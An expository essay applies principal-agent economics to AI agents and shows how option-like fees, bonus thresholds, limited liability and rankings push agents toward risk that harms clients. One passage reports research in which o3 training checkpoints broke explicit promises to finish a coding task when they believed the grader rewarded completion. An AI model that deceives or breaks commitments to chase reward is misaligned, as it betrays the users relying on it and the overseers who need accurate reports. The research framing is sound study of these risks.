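# How reward structure shapes risk-taking in AI agents acting for principals

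## Agents, principals and the three ways an AI system can be rewarded

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the agent, makes decisions on behalf of another, the principal. For example, a fund manager invests a pensioner's savings, and a loan officer lends a bank's money. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much principals lose by delegating and how the agent's pay affects that loss. Under the much older legal doctrine of agency, the agent owes the principal loyalty and acts under the principal's control. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies both traditions to AI agents, meaning software that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. In one of his examples, the principal is a user who tells such an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000 of the user's money.

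Delegation becomes difficult when the principal cannot see what the agent does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine, where a find is worth either 2,000 or 500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds, but the employer cannot observe how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing from the extra effort and shirks, and the mine yields 1,000 on average. A bonus of 100 for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner, and the employer's average profit after the bonus rises to about 1,433. Economists call such an arrangement a contract, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) defines as a performance-based payment scheme. The relevant part here is the pay schedule, the rule that turns the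 principal's outcome into the agent's reward.

In the mine, the hidden choice is how hard to work. An agent that trades, lends or allocates resources also chooses how much risk to take, and the principal may not see that choice either. The way the agent is rewarded can distort how much risk it takes, even if it has no reason to avoid effort.

### A safe option, a risky option and a 10% share

Suppose a client has 100 and the agent must choose between two options. Safe ends at 104 for certain. Risky ends at 130 or 70 with equal chance, so its mean is 100. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. Safe has a variance of zero. Risky has a variance of 900, because both of its outcomes are 30 from the mean.

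A risk-neutral decision-maker values Risky at its average of 100, a risk-averse one at less and a risk-seeking one at more. This value is called the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the decision-maker finds exactly as good as the gamble. Economists derive it from a utility function, *u*, which assigns a value to every amount of money, and they assume that people rank gambles by average utility. If *u* is the square root of the amount, each additional unit of money adds less utility than the one before, and Risky's certainty equivalent is about 97.7. If *u* is the square, each additional unit adds more, and the certainty equivalent is about 104.4, so the decision-maker slightly prefers Risky to a sure 104.

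Now let *x* stand for the final value of the client's money and *w*(*x*) for the agent's pay. The agent ranks the options by

E[*u*(*w*(*x*))],

the average utility of its own pay, where E means the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A risk-neutral principal ranks the same options by

E[*x* − *w*(*x*)],

the average of what remains after the agent's pay. (A risk-averse principal would apply a utility function to that remainder.) Trouble over risk arises when the two rankings differ.

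They agree when the agent receives a plain share. Under a pay schedule of 10% of the final value, the amounts are these:

| Option | Final value | Agent's pay | Left for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 104 | 10.4 | 93.6 |
| Risky, good outcome | 130 | 13 | 117 |
| Risky, bad outcome | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Risky, on average | 100 | 10 | 90 |

A risk-neutral agent takes Safe, because 10.4 is more than 10.0, and the client would have made the same choice. This result doesn't depend on the share being 10%. Under any schedule of the form *a* + *bx*, a fixed fee plus a share between zero and one, the agent's average pay is *a* + *b*E[*x*], so a risk-neutral agent always ranks options by their average final value. A risk-averse agent has a further reason to take Safe. Under a flat fee with no share, the agent earns the same from both options, so something other than its pay must decide its choice.

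Risky is a bad choice for almost any client, since it has a lower average and a wider spread. An agent might choose it anyway because of its own taste for risk, which the formula represents with *u*. With squared utility, an agent on the 10% share would value the gamble at about 10.44, slightly more than the 10.4 that Safe pays. But an agent with no taste for risk may also choose Risky if its pay schedule, *w*, is not a straight line because it includes a bonus above some threshold, a limit on the agent's losses or a reward for outranking rivals.

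### Training reward, stated incentive and selection

For a human fund manager, *w*(*x*) is money. The manager knows the terms in advance, can spend it, and could turn down the job. An AI system ordinarily has no money of its own and no use for it. It can still be rewarded through training, through the wording of its instructions, or through someone's decision about which systems to keep.

A training reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken an agent's behaviour. The developer of an investment agent might run it through thousands of simulated choices and score each by the final value of the portfolio. The algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring choices more likely. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that the everyday meaning of "reward" misleads people about this process, and proposed "cognition-updater"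 as a substitute. A salary influences an employee who expects to receive it, whereas a training reward comes after the choice and changes the system that made it. The resulting behaviour persists after training ends and the agent is no longer scored.

A stated incentive is a payoff, goal or consequence described in the instructions, without any change to the system's training. Examples are "You will receive 10% of the profit" and an order to make $1 million. The terms are set before the agent chooses, as with a salary, but in most cases nobody pays anything afterwards, so any effect depends on how the model processes the words. Stated incentives can still treat gains and losses differently. In Kolt's example, the user sets a target of ten times the $100,000 starting capital but does not say how much of that capital the agent may lose.

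Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, doubts that such wording counts as an incentive. He defines an incentive as a reward that the principal can set and the agent can observe, that depends on verified results, and that changes what the agent can do or what it gets. Motivational language in a prompt does not meet these conditions. In 240 runs with two language models and 60 checkable tasks, he found no detectable effect of incentive wording on success (p = 0.62). By contrast, a policy that varied the computing resources available to the models raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The study measured task completion rather than risk-taking, and a trial of this size could miss a modest effect.

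Selection happens when somebody compares several agents and keeps or copies the best performer. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, treat an organisation's choice among candidate models as a phase of adoption separate from training and evaluation. Because the organisation cannot see inside a candidate, it has to rely on signs such as benchmark scores. Similarly, a fund might run ten trading agents for a year and use their returns to select the one that made the most money. The surviving agent receives nothing, its parameters stay the same, and it may have had no information about the comparison. Selection changes which agent handles the money next year. Promotion has the same effect inside a firm, except that employees know about promotions and work towards them.

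These can all apply to one agent at once, and they can conflict. A developer may have trained it on average return, a user may tell it to double the money by Friday, and the fund may stop using it unless it ranks first. When they conflict, the formula has no single *w*.

### Kolt's objection and the reply to it

Researchers disagree about whether the economics of pay applies to AI agents. Kolt thinks it mostly does not. He argues that incentive schemes such as profit shares and penalties work by harnessing the agent's self-interest, which is "arguably absent" in AI systems. He cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and maximise whatever people program them to maximise. Pay-for-performance therefore "cannot be readily applied" to them unless someone first instils a kind of self-interest, which might make matters worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher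 Matthew Oliver on the irony that a program caring about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, which is the problem agency law exists to solve.

Legal scholars expressed this view long before current AI systems existed. The preprint of Kolt (2025) quotes Anthony Bellia's 2001 statement that a bot "is not a utility maximizer". Kolt does not conclude that an agent without self-interest will be faithful. He notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that these agents do not by default show users the undivided loyalty that the law expects of a human agent.

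The objection is right about salaries, but it assumes that a reward can affect behaviour only through something the agent wants. Training and selection can both change behaviour without this. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. The robot need not want the button pressed, or represent the button at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a language model can reliably take high-reward actions without any internal representation of reward.

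If the investment agent takes the robot's place and the developer scores it by some schedule *w*, training will tend to favour whichever option brings the higher average score. If *w* favours Risky, the result is an agent that takes Risky. If several of the fund's ten agents gambled independently and the fund keeps the richest, it will probably keep one that gambled and won. A score, or a rule for keeping agents, that departs from what is good for the client is therefore enough to create Oliver's conflict of interest, even in a program that has no preferences about its own resources.

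Turner's own argument shows a limit to the reply. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced animals that pursue food, company and sex, and few of them pursue fitness as such. Similarly, an agent that earned high scores under *w* may not have learned to pursue *w*. It may have learned a rule of thumb that happened to score well, such as buying whatever has recently risen, and may apply the rule where it no longer works. E[*u*(*w*(*x*))] then describes how the agent behaves in situations like those of its training, but is a much weaker guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

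Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, propose modelling an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus its own costs, as a human contractor might. They acknowledge that this rests partly on conflating the agent with the company that provides it, and that how AI agents respond to incentives "is less clear and depends on training". Their preliminary evidence is a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex engineering tasks. They connect the decline with two design changes: the model began to decide how long to think, and its default effort moved to a middle setting. Because a company made those changes, they are evidence that a provider economises, but they leave open whether the model would respond to a payment. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between work that treats the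 service provider as the agent and its own set-up, which treats the language model as the agent.

There is better evidence that some models learn to track what earns them reward. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the reverse. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they implied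 that it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the model became more sensitive to what the grader rewards as training went on. A grader's approval is not money, and these were unfinished models with no investments to manage, but the result makes it hard to argue that such systems have nothing resembling responsiveness to reward.

Kolt's objection still largely applies to stated incentives. No learning algorithm or selector backs the promise, so its effect depends entirely on whether the model responds to the words.

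His second complaint is that incentive design treats a problem of motivation, when AI agents often fail because they lack competence. In the choice between Safe and Risky, an agent that wrongly put the chance of the good outcome at 60% would calculate that Risky averages 106 and, on a 10% share, choose it in good faith. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) covers the general case, in which principal and agent hold different models of how actions lead to outcomes, and warns that a principal who ignores the mismatch may offer a poor contract or one that the agent rejects. A single choice of Risky could therefore reflect a mistake about the odds, a taste for risk or the terms of pay. To isolate the effect of pay, an experimenter has to change the pay schedule, keep the options and the information about them the same, and see whether the choice changes.

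## Convex pay, bonus thresholds and limited liability

Suppose that Safe and Risky stay exactly as they were and only the pay schedule changes. The agent no longer gets 10% of the final value. It gets 20% of any gain above 100, and nothing if there is no gain:

*w*(*x*) = 0.2 × max(*x* − 100, 0).

Safe ends at 104 and pays the agent 0.8. Risky pays 6 when it ends at 130 and nothing when it ends at 70, an average of 3.0, so a risk-neutral agent now takes Risky. After the fee, the client has 97 on average under Risky, compared with 103.2 under Safe. On average, choosing Risky earns the agent 2.2 more and leaves the client with 6.2 less.

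Hedge funds use this kind of fee. *PSAHARA Utility Family* (Liu and Shen, 2024) describes the typical contract as "2–20", meaning 2% of the fund's value plus 20% of its excess profit. Adding the 2% hardly matters in the example, where Safe then pays 2.88 and Risky 5.0 on average. The 20% part works like a call option, which pays the amount by which a price exceeds a fixed level, called the strike (100 in the example), and nothing below it.

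Such fees encourage managers to gamble as a side effect, but clients accept them for the same reason that the mine owner paid a bonus. A manager on a flat percentage earns little more in a good year than in a mediocre one. *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks* (2014), by the economist Itamar Drechsler, suggests that a performance fee may be important for getting managers to work hard and share what they know.

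### Jensen's inequality

The 20% fee is an example of convex pay, a schedule whose slope rises with the outcome. Its slope is zero below 100 and 0.2 above. Jensen's inequality states that for any convex *w*,

E[*w*(*x*)] ≥ *w*(E[*x*]).

In words, the average pay from a gamble is at least as high as the pay from getting the gamble's average outcome for certain.

The proof uses a straight line that touches the graph of *w* at the average outcome and never rises above it. Such a line always exists for a convex curve. The line's average height over all the outcomes equals its height at the average outcome, where it touches *w*. Since *w* is never below the line, the average of *w* must be at least as large as *w* at the average outcome. For Risky, the average outcome is 100 and *w*(100) is zero, but the average fee is 3.0, so the entire average fee is a reward for spread.

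That reward grows with the size of the gamble. An even chance of 100 + *s* or 100 − *s* pays the agent 0.1*s* on average, which is more than Safe's 0.8 when *s* exceeds 8. The agent will also accept a much lower average outcome in exchange for more spread. A gamble that ends at 108 or 48 with equal chance averages 78, but it pays the agent 1.6 or nothing, which is also 0.8 on average. A risk-neutral agent is therefore indifferent between that gamble and a sure 104.

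Spread raises the agent's expected fee only when the possible outcomes fall on both sides of the strike. An even chance of 110 or 130 pays 4 on average, the same as a sure 120, because both outcomes lie where the schedule's slope is 0.2. An even chance of 60 or 80 pays nothing, and so does a sure 70. An agent far below the strike has no chance of a fee unless it takes a very large gamble.

### Losses the agent does not bear

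Limited liability can make a linear pay schedule convex. Suppose the agent receives 20% of gains above 100 and must pay 20% of losses below 100. Risky brings the agent 6 or −6, an average of zero, and Safe brings 0.8, so the agent chooses Safe. Now suppose the agent can pay at most 2, perhaps because it has no more. Risky now brings 6 or −2, an average of 2.0, so the agent chooses Risky. It returns to Safe only if it can be made to pay more than 4.4. If the agent cannot be made to pay anything, the schedule is the same as the option fee.

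An AI agent has no money of its own, so a promise that it will share a client's losses means nothing unless a company backs it. A training reward can also cap the agent's penalty for losses. If a developer scores every bankrupt simulated portfolio as zero, however large its debts, training does not favor a small bankruptcy over a large one.

The effect is strongest after losses. An agent whose fund has fallen to 80 earns nothing under the option fee if it takes no further risk. If it takes a bet with an even chance of ending at 110 or 30, it earns 1 on average, although the client's average falls to 70 before fees. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The agent has already lost its fee for the year, and the client bears any further losses.

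### Bonus thresholds

A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum for reaching a set level and nothing extra for exceeding it. With a bonus of 5 for reaching 110, Safe earns the agent nothing and Risky earns it 2.5 on average, so the agent chooses Risky. If the threshold is 103 instead, Safe earns 5 for certain and Risky still earns only 2.5 on average, so the agent chooses Safe.

| Pay schedule | Pay from Safe | Average pay from Risky | Choice of a risk-neutral agent |
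|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of final value | 10.4 | 10.0 | Safe |
| 20% of gains above 100 | 0.8 | 3.0 | Risky |
| 20% of gains and losses, with the agent's loss capped at 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Risky |
| Bonus of 5 for reaching 110 | 0 | 2.5 | Risky |
| Bonus of 5 for reaching 103 | 5 | 2.5 | Safe |

A pay schedule with a step in it is neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality doesn't determine whether the agent will prefer risk. An agent that cares only about the bonus maximises the probability of reaching the threshold. If a safe option reaches it, the agent takes that option. Otherwise it picks whatever has the best chance of reaching the threshold, regardless of how far short it might fall. With the threshold at 110, such an agent would choose Risky over a sure 109, and would choose a gamble with a 60% chance of 110 and a 40% chance of losing everything over Risky.

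Kolt's user, who wants $100,000 turned into $1 million, has set a threshold of this kind. If the agent had no skill and could only place fair bets, the average outcome would stay at $100,000, so the chance of reaching $1 million could not exceed one in ten. The agent could get that chance by staking everything on a single bet at those odds, which would leave the user with nothing nine times out of ten. A skilled agent would have better odds, but if its instructions mention only the target, it has no reason to protect the money along the way.

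A recent model of share trading appears to contradict this account. In *Shortermism and excessive risk taking in optimal execution with a target performance*, Barucci and Lan (2025) consider a broker who must sell a block of shares for their owner. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but holding the shares exposes the broker to price movements. The performance measure also deducts a penalty that grows with the square of the number of unsold shares. The broker receives a fixed payment if performance reaches an upper barrier and nothing if it hits a lower barrier first.

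In their solution, the broker sells a constant fraction of the remaining shares per unit of time,

(2γ − *b*) / 2*l*,

where γ sets the penalty on unsold shares, *b* the lasting effect of a sale on the price and *l* its temporary effect. An ordinary broker, who maximises average performance at a closing date, sells at an almost even pace. The difference is large. With the paper's baseline values (γ = 0.1, *b* = *l* = 0.001), the formulas imply that the broker with the target holds about 14% of the shares after one fiftieth of the trading period, while the ordinary broker still holds 98%. Early on, the hurried strategy brings a higher average performance with less dispersion. Over a longer horizon its average is lower and its dispersion greater. Barucci and Lan conclude that a target of this kind causes short-termism without excessive risk-taking.

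Part of the explanation is that this broker has few ways to gamble. It cannot borrow or switch to a more volatile share. It decides only how fast to sell, and selling quickly removes risk.

The strategy that Barucci and Lan call optimal also serves the broker's stated goal far worse than selling nothing in one case. In a simulation with γ = 0.05, a broker following the strategy has less than a 5% chance of reaching a target 5% above the starting value, because it runs out of shares first. If the broker sold nothing, its performance would follow the share price, which has no trend in the model when nobody sells, until it reached either the target or a lower barrier equally far from the start. The broker would collect the payment about half the time and hit the lower barrier the other half. The paper's finding of caution describes the supposedly optimal strategy, so it is weak evidence about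 what a target bonus would lead a broker to do.

### When convex pay makes an agent more cautious

The calculations so far assumed a risk-neutral agent. If the agent is risk-averse, convex pay can either increase or reduce risk-taking. Stephen Ross made this point in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004), rejecting the common belief that options always make managers more willing to take risks.

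His argument rests on a measure called absolute risk aversion, *r* = −*u*″/*u*′, where *u*′ is the slope of the utility function and *u*″ the rate at which that slope changes. It is zero for a risk-neutral agent and positive for a risk-averse one. Differentiating the agent's utility, *u*(*w*(*x*)), twice with respect to *x* gives its risk aversion towards the client's money:

*R*(*x*) = *r*(*w*(*x*)) × *w*′(*x*) − *w*″(*x*)/*w*′(*x*).

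Ross compared this with *r*(*x*), the risk aversion the agent would have if it owned the whole fund, and separated the difference into three effects.

The last term is the convexity effect. Where the pay schedule gets steeper, *w*″ is positive and the term lowers the agent's risk aversion, as Jensen's inequality suggests.

The translation effect arises because the agent evaluates risk at its own pay, *w*(*x*), instead of at *x*. With most utility functions economists use, including the square root, people become less risk averse as they get richer, so a schedule that pays the agent little makes it more cautious.

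The magnification effect comes from *w*′(*x*), the agent's share of each additional unit. When this share is larger, each swing in the fund changes the agent's pay more, so the agent dislikes the swings more.

Magnification can reverse the choice between Safe and Risky. An agent with private wealth of 0.1 and a logarithmic utility function values an even gamble at the geometric mean of its two outcomes (the square root of their product). With a fee of 2% of gains above 100, Safe leaves the agent with 0.18 and Risky leaves it with 0.70 or 0.10, which it values at about 0.26, so it takes Risky. With a fee of 20%, Safe leaves it with 0.90 and Risky leaves it with 6.10 or 0.10, which it values at only 0.78. The agent now takes Safe because it has more to lose, although the kink in the fee schedule is still at 100.

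The agent's choice also depends on where the fee starts, because a fee that is already worth something gives the agent a reason to protect it. If the 20% applies to gains above 90, Safe pays 2.8 and Risky pays 8 or nothing. A risk-neutral agent still prefers Risky, which pays 4 on average. An agent with no other wealth and square-root utility values Risky at 2.0 and takes Safe. With the starting point back at 100, the same agent values Risky at 1.5 and prefers it to Safe, which pays 0.8.

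Ross's result depends on the agent being risk averse about its own pay. If a learning algorithm reinforces whatever raises the average score, the agent's risk aversion, *r*, is zero, so the translation and magnification effects disappear and only the convexity effect remains. The result is therefore much less reassuring about an AI agent trained on average score than about a risk-averse human manager.

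### The concave envelope and Carpenter's manager

A fund manager usually trades continuously rather than choosing once between two gambles, and can create almost any distribution of outcomes that the market allows. Economists solve this harder problem with the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the manager's utility.

*Portfolio Optimization under Convex Incentive Schemes* (Bichuch and Sturm, 2018) gives an example in which the manager receives a quarter of the fund's value above 3 and values a fee at twice its square root. The manager's utility is therefore zero if the fund ends at *x* ≤ 3, and √(*x* − 3) if it ends higher. A certain value of 3 gives the manager no utility, but an even chance of 0 or 6 has the same average value and gives an average utility of half of √3, or about 0.87. The average utilities of gambles between 0 and 6 lie on a straight line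 from the origin to the utility curve at 6. This line is the first part of the concave envelope, which follows the utility curve from 6 upwards.

For any fund value strictly between 0 and 6, the manager prefers a gamble between 0 and 6 to a certain outcome with the same average. A sure 4 gives a utility of 1, while a one-third chance of 0 and a two-thirds chance of 6 gives about 1.15. Even at 5, well above the strike, the gamble is slightly better (1.44 against 1.41). Above 6, the manager gains nothing from extra spread. The best strategy therefore never leaves the fund strictly between 0 and 6 at the end.

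One can find that strategy by replacing the utility curve with its envelope and solving the resulting problem with standard methods. Bichuch and Sturm give conditions under which the solution also solves the original problem and is unique. The standard model of share prices meets these conditions if the expected return on shares differs from the return on the riskless asset. They also give counterexamples in which this method fails.

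The straight part, where the manager gambles, extends further the more tolerant of risk the manager is. For utility of the form *x*ᵖ/*p*, with *p* between 0 and 1, it ends at the strike divided by 1 − *p*. For square-root utility, *p* = ½, so it ends at twice the strike. As *p* approaches 1, which is risk neutrality, it grows without limit. The size of the fee does not affect where it ends. By contrast, a manager with logarithmic utility and no other income finds earning nothing infinitely bad. If the fund starts safely above the strike, this manager never lets it finish below, so an option fee produces extreme caution.

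The best-known application is *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000), which solves the trading problem of a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the fund. Under the best strategy, the fund ends either far above the option's strike price or far below it. As the fund's value approaches zero, the manager raises volatility without limit, because only a very large gain could bring the option back into the money. An earlier working paper, *The Optimal Dynamic Investment Policy for A Fund Manager* (Carpenter, 1997), finds that the manager moderates risk as the fund grows. If the manager has constant relative risk aversion, volatility settles at the Merton constant, the level the manager would choose when investing their own money.

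Carpenter also found that the manager sometimes chooses less volatility with the option than without it, and that giving the manager more options lowers volatility further. The logarithmic agent above likewise became cautious when its fee rose from 2% to 20%. In Carpenter's model, if a fund manager is taking large risks, reducing the performance fee without changing its other terms would lead the manager to take even more risk.

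Carpenter's manager has conventional preferences and becomes very averse to losing what little it has when it is poor. Liu and Shen asked whether a manager would still gamble if it instead became less concerned about further losses once its wealth fell below some level. They also let the fund's value go below zero and made the manager bear a small share of the shortfall, so their manager has no limited liability. They found that the manager still gambles on the straight parts of the envelope, and that a kink in the pay schedule is enough to cause this. When they applied the resulting strategy to historical US stock market data, it produced high returns and high volatility. This result describes what an ideal manager with these preferences would have done, not whether real managers behave this way.

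### High-water marks and longer horizons

Most hedge funds pay the manager a performance fee only on gains above a high-water mark, the highest value the fund has previously reached. A fund that falls from a high-water mark of 100 to 70 must climb back to 100, a gain of about 43%, before its manager can earn a performance fee again. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Andrews and Gadgil, 2024) cites an industry figure that roughly 85% of funds reporting to one large data vendor in 2020 had a high-water mark.

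A high-water mark discourages risk only if the manager will stay beyond the current year, because a loss then reduces later fees. In a multi-year version of the example, the agent chooses each year between a sure gain of 4% (Safe) and an even chance of gaining or losing 30% (Risky). Fees are not deducted from the fund, and the agent makes whatever choice is best for it in later years. Over one year, Risky earns the agent 2.2 more in expected fees. Over two years, starting with Safe earns an expected 0.8 in the first year and 3.12 in the second, or 3.92 in total. Starting with Risky earns an expected 3.0 in the first year. After a win, the agent expects another 3.9 in the second year. After a loss, the fund stands at 70 and cannot get back to 100 within a year, so the agent earns nothing more. The expected total is 4.95, which reduces the advantage of Risky to about 1.0. Over three years,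 the advantage is about 0.7.

Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-Water Marks*, extended this reasoning to a manager with no fixed end date. Their manager is risk-neutral and earns an option-like fee, yet puts a constant fraction of the fund into a well-diversified risky portfolio and keeps the rest in the riskless asset, as an investor with constant relative risk aversion would. One would expect such a manager to borrow as much as possible and bet it all. They conclude that convex pay causes risk-seeking only in combination with a finite horizon. According to Drechsler, an indefinite horizon makes the manager's total expected earnings a concave function of the fund's value, even though the fee itself is convex. The manager still invests boldly, with less risk aversion than an investor with logarithmic utility.

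*Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* reports that a manager who plans over several years no longer benefits from sharply changing risk near the high-water mark, but may still gamble for resurrection when the fund's value is very low. At that point, the manager has few future fees left to protect. *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks* finds that when limits on risk bind, the manager may do best to walk away from the fund.

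An AI agent's horizon is partly a design decision. If a developer trains an investment agent on simulated years, scores each year separately and then resets the account, the agent is in the one-year case, where losses don't reduce its later rewards. The algorithm would favour Risky even if the client intended to keep the money invested for decades.

### Evidence from hedge funds

These models predict that managers who have fallen behind will raise the risk of their funds. Andrews and Gadgil, economists at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, tested this with confidential filings that large hedge funds must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most earlier studies used commercial databases, where funds report voluntarily and can withhold bad results. Their sample covers 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022, and the median fund held about $1.1 billion.

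They measured each fund's volatility as the standard deviation of its monthly returns, which averages about 4%. They then tested whether a fund's performance through June explained the change in its volatility from the first half of the year to the second. They controlled for first-half volatility, because an unusually calm or turbulent half-year tends to be followed by a more normal one, and for the year and the fund's strategy.

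Funds below their high-water mark in June raised volatility by 0.1 percentage points more than the others, according to the paper's table of results, though the figure is 0.2 in its introduction. The worst-performing fifth of funds raised volatility by 0.4 points more than the middle of the field, and the best-performing fifth by 0.2 points more. The increase among the worst performers is consistent with gambling after losses. The increase among the best is harder to explain by the fee alone, and may reflect the new money that investors bring to top-ranked funds.

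These effects were modest and varied from year to year. An increase of 0.1 points is about one fortieth of the 4% average, and even the worst-performing fifth added only about a tenth. In 2022, funds below their high-water mark raised volatility by 0.8 points more than the others. In 2020 the relationship was reversed, and in four of the ten years there was no clear difference. An earlier study by Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001) found that poor performers hardly changed their risk. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that strategic reporting to commercial databases, changes in the industry or a different mix of funds could explain the disagreement.

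Some of the findings fit the idea that managers gamble when others bear the losses. Among funds whose managers had none of their own money invested, those below the high-water mark raised volatility by about 0.3 points more than those above it. The difference almost disappeared when managers had a stake. But a stake did not reliably change how the worst-performing fifth of funds behaved, where it would be most useful. Funds that borrowed also raised risk less after poor results, possibly because their lenders were watching or forced them to sell.

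The results also suggest that managers had motives beyond the performance fee. A fund in the bottom fifth whose investors could all withdraw within 30 days raised volatility by 0.2 points more than a similar fund whose investors could not. Its manager had reason to fear losing the fund's assets and the regular management fee they generated. The study cannot separate this fear from the effect of the performance fee because the contracts were not randomly assigned. Funds with different terms also attract different managers and investors, and a market shock can both push a fund below its mark and make its later returns more volatile.

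### Evidence from loan officers

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the pay schedule. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper recruited experienced loan officers from commercial banks in India. The officers assessed real past loan applications, and the researchers varied how these decisions affected the officers' pay.

Limited liability matters a great deal in lending because a default usually costs far more than a good loan earns. Suppose a loan earns the bank 10 if the borrower repays and costs it 50 otherwise. An officer who shares 10% of both gains and losses gains 1 or loses 5, and should approve the loan only if the chance of default is below one in six, which is also the bank's cut-off. If the officer can lose at most 1, the officer's cut-off rises to one in two. If the officer can lose nothing, any loan with some chance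 of repayment is worth approving from the officer's point of view.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper found that loan officers examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions when they had strong incentives tied to loan performance. Limited liability and delayed pay both weakened this benefit. The officers' response did not depend on how risk averse, optimistic or overconfident they were. The experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of pay than the hedge-fund study does, because the applications stayed the same while the pay schedule changed, but the stakes were smaller than in a real career.

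Cole, Kanz and Klapper report that incentives also distorted how the officers assessed credit risk, even among professionals with many years of experience. In the earlier example, an agent paid to take Risky may also come to overestimate the chance that Risky ends at 130. A principal reading the agent's risk assessment could then mistake an error caused by the pay for an honest one about the odds.

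## Tournaments and rankings

A tournament rewards an agent's rank among rivals, so a 4% gain can earn the agent the whole prize or nothing, depending on how the others did. An option fee, by contrast, depends only on the return on the client's own money. Fund managers compete in tournaments for investors' money, and employees compete in them for promotion. A company that runs several AI agents and keeps the one with the highest return also rewards rank.

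### Why rank rewards spread

Suppose five agents each manage 100 for a different client, and each chooses between Safe, which always turns the 100 into 104, and Risky, which turns it into 130 or 70 with equal probability. The agent whose client ends with the most money wins a prize of 10, and agents who tie for first place share it.

If all four rivals hold Safe, an agent that also holds Safe gets a fifth of the prize, or 2. If it takes Risky instead, it finishes alone at the top half of the time and wins the whole prize of 10, and otherwise gets nothing. The agent therefore gets 5 on average from taking Risky, but the client's average outcome falls from 104 to 100.

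The size of a loss doesn't affect the agent's reward. A gamble with a 21% chance of 105 and a 79% chance of losing everything would still earn the agent 2.1 on average, more than Safe would. With five agents, any gamble with more than a one-in-five chance of beating 104 is worth taking, and with a hundred agents the threshold falls to one in a hundred.

Risky remains the better choice if the rivals gamble too, as long as the bets are independent. When all four rivals take Risky, Safe wins the prize of 10 only if all four lose, which happens one time in sixteen, so it is worth about 0.6. Risky is worth 2, because all five agents then have the same chance of winning. Risky is also worth more than Safe when one, two or three of the rivals gamble. All five risk-neutral agents therefore take Risky, and each expects 2, the same as if all had chosen Safe, while each client is 4 worse off on average.

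Risk aversion offers less protection here than under an option fee. If a random draw settled ties, each agent would end with either 10 or nothing, and even a very risk-averse agent would maximise its chance of getting the 10.

Two agents who start level are an exception. If one holds Safe, the other can choose Safe and get half the prize, or choose Risky and win the whole prize half the time, so both options are worth 5 on average. Agents have a reason to take risks when gambling gives them a better chance of winning than playing safe. This is usually the case in a large field, and it is also the case for any agent that has fallen behind.

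Rewarding agents by rank can also weaken their incentive to work, which is a main reason for rewarding performance. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, cite a prediction by Hvide (2002) that agents in a winner-takes-all tournament will choose the greatest possible risk and no effort, however large the gap between the prizes, because effort has less effect on who wins when results depend more on luck. Suppose the difference between two agents' results follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An agent that works hard enough to add 1 to its own result raises its chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. If both agents take enough risk to raise the standard deviation to 40, the same effort adds only about 1 point. In an experiment by Nieken (2010), also cited by Brookins and colleagues, participants chose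 less effort when the tournament was noisier, but they did not choose the highest level of risk as the theory predicts.

### Leaders and laggards

Suppose one agent leads another by 110 to 100. Each can choose Safe, which adds 4 for certain, or Risky, which has an even chance of adding or subtracting 30. If the laggard chooses Safe and ends at 104, the leader is certain to win with Safe, at 114, but wins only half the time with Risky, which takes it to 140 or 80. If the leader chooses Safe, the laggard is certain to lose with Safe, but Risky gives it an even chance of reaching 130 and winning. The usual conclusion is that leaders play safe to protect their position and laggards gamble.

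This conclusion assumes that the other agent holds Safe. The leader's chance of winning in all four cases, with independent bets, is as follows:

| | Laggard holds Safe | Laggard takes Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds Safe | 100% | 50% |
| Leader takes Risky | 50% | 75% |

The leader does best by matching the laggard's choice, so a leader that expects the laggard to gamble has a reason to gamble as well. The laggard does best by choosing differently from the leader. If they choose at the same time, each could exploit a predictable opponent, so both randomize. In equilibrium, each chooses Risky two thirds of the time, and the leader wins two thirds of the time.

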